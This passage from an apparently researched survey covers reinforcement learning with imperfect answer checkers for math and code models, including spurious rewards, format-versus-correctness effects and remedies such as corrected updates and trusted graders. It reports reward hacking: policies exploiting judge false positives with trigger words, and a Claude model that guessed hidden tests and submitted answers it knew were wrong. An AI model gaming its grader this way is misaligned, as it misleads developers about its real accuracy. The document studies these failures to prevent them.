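One habit that training likely strengthens in Qwen2.5-Math models is reasoning by writing code without running it. Its frequency rose from 65% to over 90% with rewards unrelated to correctness. Strengthening such a habit raises the score if the habit tends to produce right answers. But in the decimal-sum experiment by Egashira and colleagues, rewarding the word "python" led models to invent the output of code, and accuracy collapsed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how widely the policy spreads its choices, and warns that a policy can narrow to a poor solution.

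Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B again improved, while Llama-3.1-8B barely changed or got worse. Qwen's instruction-tuned version, which had already learned to follow prompts, also gained little. Much of the base model's apparent gain came from adapting to the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. Without the template, the model scored about as high even before this training. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization, but a model that had never seen the test could also do badly with an unfamiliar template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

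The starting scores may also have been too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Most of the baselines were lower, and quite a few trained models scored below what the untrained model scored when measured properly. They suggest that better answer extraction, different sampling settings or worked examples in the prompt could produce the same improvement without training.

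The difference matters for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training in Shao and colleagues' evaluation and 63.6% in Zeng and colleagues'. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards would be about 7 points instead of 21, and from accurate rewards about 15 instead of 29. This correction is rough, because a better evaluation might also have raised the scores after training.

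Random rewards can also affect models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. After 500 steps, its accuracy depended sharply on whether the tokens appeared inside an instruction to solve a math problem. The prompt can apparently bring out abilities that the reward doesn't teach.

These results are evidence that developers can mistake format gains for reasoning gains, but not that format displaces correctness. Qwen's scores rose, and where Llama's fell, the rewards were random and so favoured no format that could have displaced correctness.

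### Penalties for a missing box

Zeng and colleagues come closer to testing whether models learn format at the expense of correctness. They normally gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no reward for format. In a separate comparison, they gave −1 to any response that broke the format rule, such as one without a boxed answer.

When training penalized responses that broke the format rule, Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled to follow it, soon wrote much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the rule from the start but did worse later in training, and its reasoning became shorter. In the main runs, which didn't use the penalty, Llama's average on six math tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and Qwen's from 40.3% to 55.2%.

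Zeng and colleagues explain that the penalty punishes many correct attempts. This explanation fits Llama better than Qwen, which seldom broke the format rule at first. A hypothetical group of eight rollouts shows that the penalty also has an effect that an ordinary false negative doesn't.

| Rollout | Number | Advantage if a missing box earns 0 | Advantage if a missing box earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
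| Correct, in a box | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong, in a box | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Correct, no box | 3 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| Wrong, no box | 2 | −0.38 | −0.71 |

A checker that can't find an unboxed answer scores it the same as any wrong answer. With the penalty, a boxed wrong answer earns more than an unboxed correct one, so training directly favours format over correctness. The collapse is therefore stronger evidence against harsh format rewards than against checkers that mistakenly reject correct answers.

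The size of the format reward seems to matter. With DeepSeek's bonus for reasoning markers, a wrong answer with the markers received the same reward as a correct answer without them, yet R1-Zero still improved greatly.

### Settling on the less accurate format

A policy can also converge on a worse format when the checker scores all formats the same way. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on datasets of solved math problems, each with a distinct format: short programs in TinyGSM, code in another style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer.

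A 150-million-parameter model previously trained on all three collections switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy improved most during the switch. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end, which suggests that the narrower range of solutions did some harm. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some of the prose solutions, with about the same single-attempt accuracy.

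In most runs, the model settled on the format in which it had been most accurate. Of two models trained on only TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one followed this pattern and the other did not. The first, trained on four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, began with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but switched to TinyGSM's and improved. The second, trained on eight copies, began with a similar mix. TinyGSM's format was again more accurate at the start, yet this model shifted to OpenMathInstruct1's. Its accuracy fell during the shift, and it finished less accurate than the first model.

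In the second model, format displaced correctness even though the checker was unbiased. The earlier inequality for when a policy switches forms predicts the opposite, since the more accurate form should win when there are no mistaken rejections. The inequality describes the average direction of an update and evidently omits something that matters over a whole run. A checker that rejects the better format could presumably make such failures more common. But a policy that ends up with a worse format after training with a biased checker might have done so anyway, so measuring the effect of the bias requires a comparison with an unbiased checker.

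The preferred format also depends on the model's size. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to settle on prose and were more accurate than the small models trained on the same data.

### What changing format costs

Chang and colleagues tested fairly directly whether learning a new format holds a model back. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer in a box, which the model already did often, and another to answer after four hash marks, which it rarely did. The table shows the share of GSM8K test problems that each copy answered correctly in its required format.

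| Required format | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box (familiar) | 68.8% | 75.8% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Hash marks (unfamiliar) | 7.1% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 78.4% |

The copy with the unfamiliar format caught up within 100 steps and was not behind at the end. This result comes from only one run of each kind, on easy problems, but it agrees with the delays that Egashira and colleagues found on sums of decimals.

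In a second test, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions instead of training it with rewards. They used two versions of the same 7,377 solutions, which differed only in whether the final answer was in a box or after hash marks. Each fine-tuned copy almost always used the format it was trained on. Averaged over three seeds and both kinds of request, the lenient scores were 54.4% for the hash-mark copies and 55.5% for the box copies. Training on the worked solutions therefore lowered accuracy well below the model's original 70%, but the change of format added little to the loss.

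The format led to wrong final answers when the problems had more complicated answers. Chang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K to put its answer after hash marks and tested it on MATH-500. In 67 of 500 responses, the model put the correct answer in a box and then wrote a different, wrong answer after the hash marks. In one case it derived −50 and reported 50. This is possibly because the training answers were plain numbers, so the model had no practice writing anything else after the hash marks.

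These responses resemble those of the Illinois students who understood the code but worded their answers worse after a mistaken mark. The model had found the right answer but got it wrong when putting it in the accepted form. People who graded a sample of responses from three such training runs estimated that the share of correct final answers had fallen by 7 to 10 points from its level before training. The margin of error runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 6, so this is only weak evidence of an overall decline.

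A study by Cai and colleagues that used both random and format-dependent checker errors found a larger loss. Gupta and Joshi list a drop for Llama-3.2-3B from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, when nothing corrected for the errors. They describe it as a loss of general capability. However, Lyu's extraction programs gave scores more than 30 points apart for the same responses on ARC-Challenge. Without a second reading of the answers, a lower score could mean either that the model lost scientific knowledge or that it now writes its answers in a different part of the response.

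### Answers chosen to suit the grader

Models that reason at length can also think about the grader. Anthropic reports in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that in about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Sometimes it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. It also worked out a scoring formula from a known baseline score and optimised for it. In some cases it presented an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

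Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found that in about 5% of sampled episodes, the model was aware of a grader without saying so. Anthropic judged this awareness exploitative in about 0.5% of the episodes.

A model that submits an answer it knows is wrong sacrifices correctness for an expected reward, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it derived 24 and wrote 48. But the 0.1% figure covers all the kinds of speculation, most of which have nothing to do with notation or layout. The figures also don't show whether faulty graders caused the behaviour.

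Thinking about the grader might even protect a model's accuracy, because a model that works out which form the grader accepts can convert its answer at the end instead of dropping the method that produced it.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Chang and colleagues ran part of the experiment needed to settle the question. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with two rewards, only one of which required the correct answer after the hash marks. The strict score rose by an average of 62.7 points with this requirement and 7.3 without it. For SmolLM2, it rose by 31.2 points with the requirement and fell by 0.8 without it. The requirement clearly taught the format, but we can't tell from the strict score which reward led to more correct answers.

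Chen and colleagues' earlier hand-graded comparison of Math-Verify and xVerify doesn't isolate the effect of rejections, because the two checkers may also accept different wrong answers. In another earlier comparison, Xu and colleagues graded most of their tests with the faulty checker itself.

A decisive experiment would train three copies of one policy on the same problems for the same number of steps. The first would use a strict checker, and the second a repaired version that accepts the correct answers the strict one rejects, but no additional wrong ones. To help explain any difference between them, the third would use a checker that rejects correct answers at random, at the same rate as the strict checker at each stage of training. The third copy would then lose as much training signal as the first, but its checker wouldn't favour any format.

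The problems should include some on which the better method usually produces an answer in a rejected form, since conforming should reduce correctness most on those. Training should continue until all three copies stop improving. People, or a grader unrelated to any of the checkers, would then mark the answers, with no indication of which copy wrote each one. They would record correctness and use of the accepted form separately.

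| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The strict copy uses the accepted form more and is equally accurate | Conforming did no lasting harm |
| The strict and random copies are both less accurate than the repaired one, by similar amounts | Lost signal explains the damage |
| The strict copy is less accurate than both others and has moved to the accepted form | Learning the format displaced correctness |

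The differences may be small. Xu and colleagues found that repairing the checker made an average difference of less than 3 points. Chance alone can separate the scores of two copies by about 3 points if each answers the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test once and gets about 75% right. The experiment would therefore need several answers per problem and several training runs for each checker, especially since Chang and colleagues saw anything from a 2.5-point rise to a 74-point fall in format-following when they changed only the seed.

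## Ways to repair the checker or limit its damage

Developers can reduce the harm from checker errors by repairing the checker, correcting training updates for its errors, fixing or filtering the training problems, or occasionally using a better grader. Researchers have usually tested each remedy against one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that had been shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

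### Repairing the checker

The easiest repair is to clean up the text before comparing it. In Xin's audit, Math-Verify's default configuration failed on about 6,290 correct rewrites, and 5,846 of them differed from the key only in spacing, line breaks or punctuation. Fixing those 5,846 failures would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%. The gain on real answers would probably be smaller, because rewrites of this kind made up half of the test. A developer can check the fix without hand grading, as Xin did, by altering answer keys and confirming the checker still accepts them.

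Xin's three-stage checker accepted every correct rewrite it could process, so a developer could drop rollouts that crash the checker instead of scoring them 0. But this also removes the penalty for writing output the checker can't read. Developers face a similar choice with responses cut off by the length limit. Gupta and Joshi report that dropping these helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

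Even after cleaning, a rule-based checker won't match 45° to π/4, so the next step is to send the answers it rejects to a language model. TinyV, a small judge trained by Xu and colleagues, works this way, and Gupta and Joshi report that it adds about 6% to the time per training step. Rechecking only the rejected answers can remove false negatives without adding any, but it can also add false positives and can't remove them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Math-Verify rejected about 7% of correct math answers, and the best small judge recognised 86% of the correct answers among those rejections. Together they would reject about 1% of correct answers, but roughly one in ten of the rejected answers that the judge accepted would be wrong.

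Huang and colleagues trained a policy with such a hybrid and gained 2.3 points over rules alone, though training took 25.7% longer. They lost most of that gain when they fine-tuned the judge to be more accurate, because the policy learned to fool it. Training with xVerify, a far more accurate checker than Math-Verify, added only 0.8 points, probably because the policy had learned to avoid Math-Verify's wrongful rejections by boxing its answers. Replacing the checker should help more when the policy can't learn to avoid such rejections, as with the complicated answers that Aggarwal and colleagues used.

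*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines a rule-based checker with a reward model that gives continuous scores. These scores can distinguish between rollouts that the rules mark identically, so a problem can still produce an update when the rules reject every rollout. Whether that update helps depends on the reward model's own errors.

A judge that accepts worthless text needs a repair aimed at false positives. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers searched for text that fooled a judge and fine-tuned the judge to reject it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search still found text that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a stronger policy might also find such text.

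Developers can also close loopholes in tests and grading scripts. In one set of tasks for AI agents, this cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the genuine success rate. An automated procedure, which ran its proposed repairs before keeping them, fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

Cai and colleagues leave the checker as it is and correct the training update for the checker's error rates. They propose two corrections, both of which assume that the errors are random.

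The backward correction replaces each mark with a value that equals the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (mark − false-positive rate) / J

The forward correction uses only the false-negative rate to change how much each rollout counts in the update. It weights an accepted rollout by that rate and a rejected one by that rate minus 1. The table shows both corrections for the earlier checker, which has 30% false negatives, 2% false positives and a J of 0.68.

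| | Backward correction | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| Value for an accepted rollout | +1.44 | +0.30 |
| Value for a rejected rollout | −0.03 | −0.70 |
| Average for a correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a wrong answer | 0 | −0.68 |

The backward values restore the original gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers. The forward values average zero for correct answers and are negative on average for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The backward correction becomes erratic when J is small. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1 and the backward values are +6 and −4, so a single mistaken mark has a large effect. The forward values for the same checker are only +0.5 and −0.5.

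Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training with an "appeal mechanism", in which a small language model rechecks some of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that the sample is about 10% of the rejections. Suppose the rules accept 540 answers and reject 460, and the model rechecks 46 of the rejections and finds that 6 were correct. That suggests about 60 of the 460 rejections were mistaken. There would then be about 600 correct answers, of which the rules rejected 60, a false-negative rate of 10%. The estimate assumes that the 540 accepted answers were correct and that the small model's verdicts are reliable.

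If a developer applies either correction to the rewards before GRPO normalises them, the normalisation cancels it. Suppose a checker accepts four of eight rollouts. Rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of +1 and −1, and corrected rewards of 1.44 and −0.03 give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scaling. The developer must therefore apply the correction after normalisation or change the normalisation itself.

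El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward formula but change the normalisation, dividing by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate marks would have had. They also tested the formula with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean and doesn't divide. The table gives final accuracy on grade-school word problems with Dr. GRPO and random errors at known rates.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Uncorrected | Corrected | Perfect checker |
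|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10% | 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40% | 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10% | 20% | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40% | 50% | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

In the third row, the corrected run scored more than five points higher than the run with a perfect checker. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also works as regularisation, helping the model generalise. A simpler explanation is that the correction makes the updates larger. Without the division, it only multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is about 1.4 in this row. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate. A developer might get much of the benefit by raising the learning rate or weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

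The correction also helped with real reward models whose error rates El Mansouri and colleagues had to estimate. It raised Llama's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model that rejects many correct answers. On coding problems, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

The results with standard GRPO are less convincing. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument, applying the formula while keeping the usual division should change nothing, yet with one reward model the score fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They take this as confirmation that the division needs correcting too, but the drop probably reflects chance or a detail of the software. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over ordinary GRPO with the two reward models, less than the 3.7-point drop.

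Cai and colleagues also tested false negatives that depended on an answer's format. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. The gain on format-dependent errors is surprising because the correction uses only the checker's mark. If the checker rejects every decimal, a correct decimal still gets −0.70, the same as a rejected wrong answer. The gain may come from the size or balance of the updates rather than from treating the rejected format more fairly. When the mistakes came from real checkers, the gain over rule-based rewards was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

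Neither correction can identify which problems have wrong answer keys. When Zhu and Kang used the forward correction with the original answer keys for BIRD's database questions, the models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected keys, and one large model did significantly worse than with ordinary GRPO.

Sampling more rollouts per problem is a cruder way to average out random errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a test of this with two small Qwen models on grade-school word problems. The accuracy gap persisted as the number of rollouts grew, and each increase helped much less than the one before.

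### Fixing or filtering the problems

According to Gupta and Joshi, the only remedy that has worked for wrong answer keys is re-checking them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 BIRD items by hand and corrected the 372 that were wrong, which raised the trained models' accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The work of checking grows with every problem added.

Developers can identify the worst test suites before training and repair those first. For short Python exercises, running 16 sampled solutions per exercise predicted which suites would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the mistaken rewards.

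Another approach is to drop problems whose answers are hard to check, or to rewrite them so that the answers are easy to check. When an answer is a fraction, the AIME often has contestants write it in lowest terms as m/n and submit m + n. The divisibility problem's answer of 1/2 would become 3, and the checker would no longer have to compare 1/2 with 0.5 or 6/12. The conversion adds a step the policy can get wrong, and different fractions can give the same sum, as 5/12 and 8/9 both give 17. It also doesn't work for proofs, explanations or most formulas.

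Xu and colleagues point out that developers often exclude problems with hard-to-check answers from both training and evaluation, so the resulting gap in ability may go unnoticed. In their experiment, models trained mostly on problems with numerical answers did worse on hard-to-check questions than models trained on harder-to-check problems with a faulty checker. For developers who want models to answer such questions, improving the checker is better than narrowing the training set.

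### Using a trusted grader now and then

A grader that is impractical to run at every step may still be practical to run occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their sums of decimals by alternating between a checker with exploitable false positives and an accurate one. In a case where the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the accurate one every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. With a trigger that caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the accurate checker every second step.

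In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger. Once nearly every rollout contains it, the faulty checker accepts them all and every advantage is zero, so only training steps that use the accurate checker change the policy. The policy can then improve at arithmetic while still opening with "Certainly".

This probably also explains why collapse is harder to prevent. A policy that invents the output of code gives almost no correct answers, so even an accurate checker has little to reward. At the 0.6% accuracy Qwen reached with the "python" trigger, a group of four rollouts contains a correct answer only about 2% of the time. The trusted grader therefore has to intervene before accuracy falls that low.

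Choosing which problems get the trusted grader may also help. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model with its own majority answers as the answer keys. Supplying correct keys for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

### Remedies from the classroom

At Illinois, students had to suspect a grading mistake before they could appeal, and some whose answers were right never did. An automatic recheck avoids this problem because it can sample rejected answers whether or not anyone suspects a mistake. Like student appeals, which rarely challenge undeserved credit, it misses false positives because accepted answers aren't re-examined. A developer who wants to catch those has to sample accepted answers too.

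Homework systems such as STACK show students how the program read a typed formula before grading it. A student who enters 4/9\*x^9/4 can see that the program read it as x⁹ divided by 9, and put brackets around the exponent 9/4. A training environment could similarly return a message when the checker can't parse an answer and let the policy resubmit before scoring. This might prevent many rejections caused by parsing, but the policy could come to depend on a message that users won't supply. At a minimum, a developer can record the text the checker extracted and read a sample of it.

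Schneider and colleagues sent doubtful answers to a teacher instead of forcing a decision. A developer can similarly leave doubtful rollouts out of the update, though this loses some signal on the hardest answers.

Instructors also choose whether to risk accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones. Li and colleagues advised accepting fewer wrong answers when students are practicing. Training a model is closer to practice than to an exam, because the marks determine what the learner does next.

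### Precision or J

Researchers disagree about the same choice for RLVR. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, so that nearly every accepted answer is correct, while Rad and colleagues advise maximising J, which weights both error rates equally. The table compares two invented checkers with random errors. Its signal rows use the earlier formula J/s to show the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers in a large group.

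| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| False-negative rate | 40% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 15% |
| J | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Precision when 10% of answers are correct | 87% | 41% |
| Signal when 10% of answers are correct | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Precision when 75% of answers are correct | 99% | 95% |
| Signal when 75% of answers are correct | 1.19 | 1.85 |

The strict checker gives a stronger signal on hard problems even though its J is lower. The lenient checker does better once the policy solves most of its problems, so neither rule of thumb suits a whole training run.

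This pattern fits two results that seem to conflict. False positives did more damage in the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, where the model never solved more than about a fifth of the problems. False negatives lowered accuracy faster in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which used grade-school problems that small Qwen models often solve already. The two studies also differ in other ways, so their results don't prove that the pattern holds.

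The formula doesn't cover errors the policy can exploit. A checker with high J and high precision at the start of training can still cause a collapse if a single word is enough to earn the reward. When the policy might find such a trigger, as with many judging models, avoiding false positives matters more than J or precision. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that replacing rules with a judge is dangerous only when the policy can trigger the judge's false positives.

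### What developers should report about a checker

If researchers say only that they trained a model with "Math-Verify" or "unit tests", readers can't assess any of these risks. Xin found that four configurations accepted between 0% and 75.1% of boxed answers, and between 0% and 100% of answers in scientific notation. Even the version of a supporting software library can change the result. Xin recommends that researchers report more about their checkers, as do Gupta and Joshi, and most of the items below come from their lists.

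| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The checker's name, version, extraction settings and supporting software | Two configurations of one library can disagree on half of the answers |
| The share of answers that got a verdict, and the score given to crashes and timeouts | A crash scored as 0 has the same effect as a rejection |
| Both error rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training | The rates change as the policy learns |
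| Whether the errors depend on format, wording or particular problems | J doesn't separate random errors from exploitable ones |
| Results of attempts to fool a judging model | Ordinary answers may never reveal the trigger |
| A trusted grader's marks beside the training reward | The reward can rise while accuracy falls |
| The grader used for the final test, separately | Some of the measured gain may be format |
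| Scores after training with random and format-only rewards | They show how much improvement doesn't depend on accurate marks |
| The variation between repeated runs | A policy may find an exploit in one run and miss it in another |

Estimating the checker's error rates requires a trusted grader for only a sample of answers. People can read 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers at the start of training and again at the end, then combine the share of mistakes in each group with the total numbers accepted and rejected to estimate both rates. They may also notice specific faults, such as a bare symbol marked correct or a correct fraction marked wrong because of a full stop.
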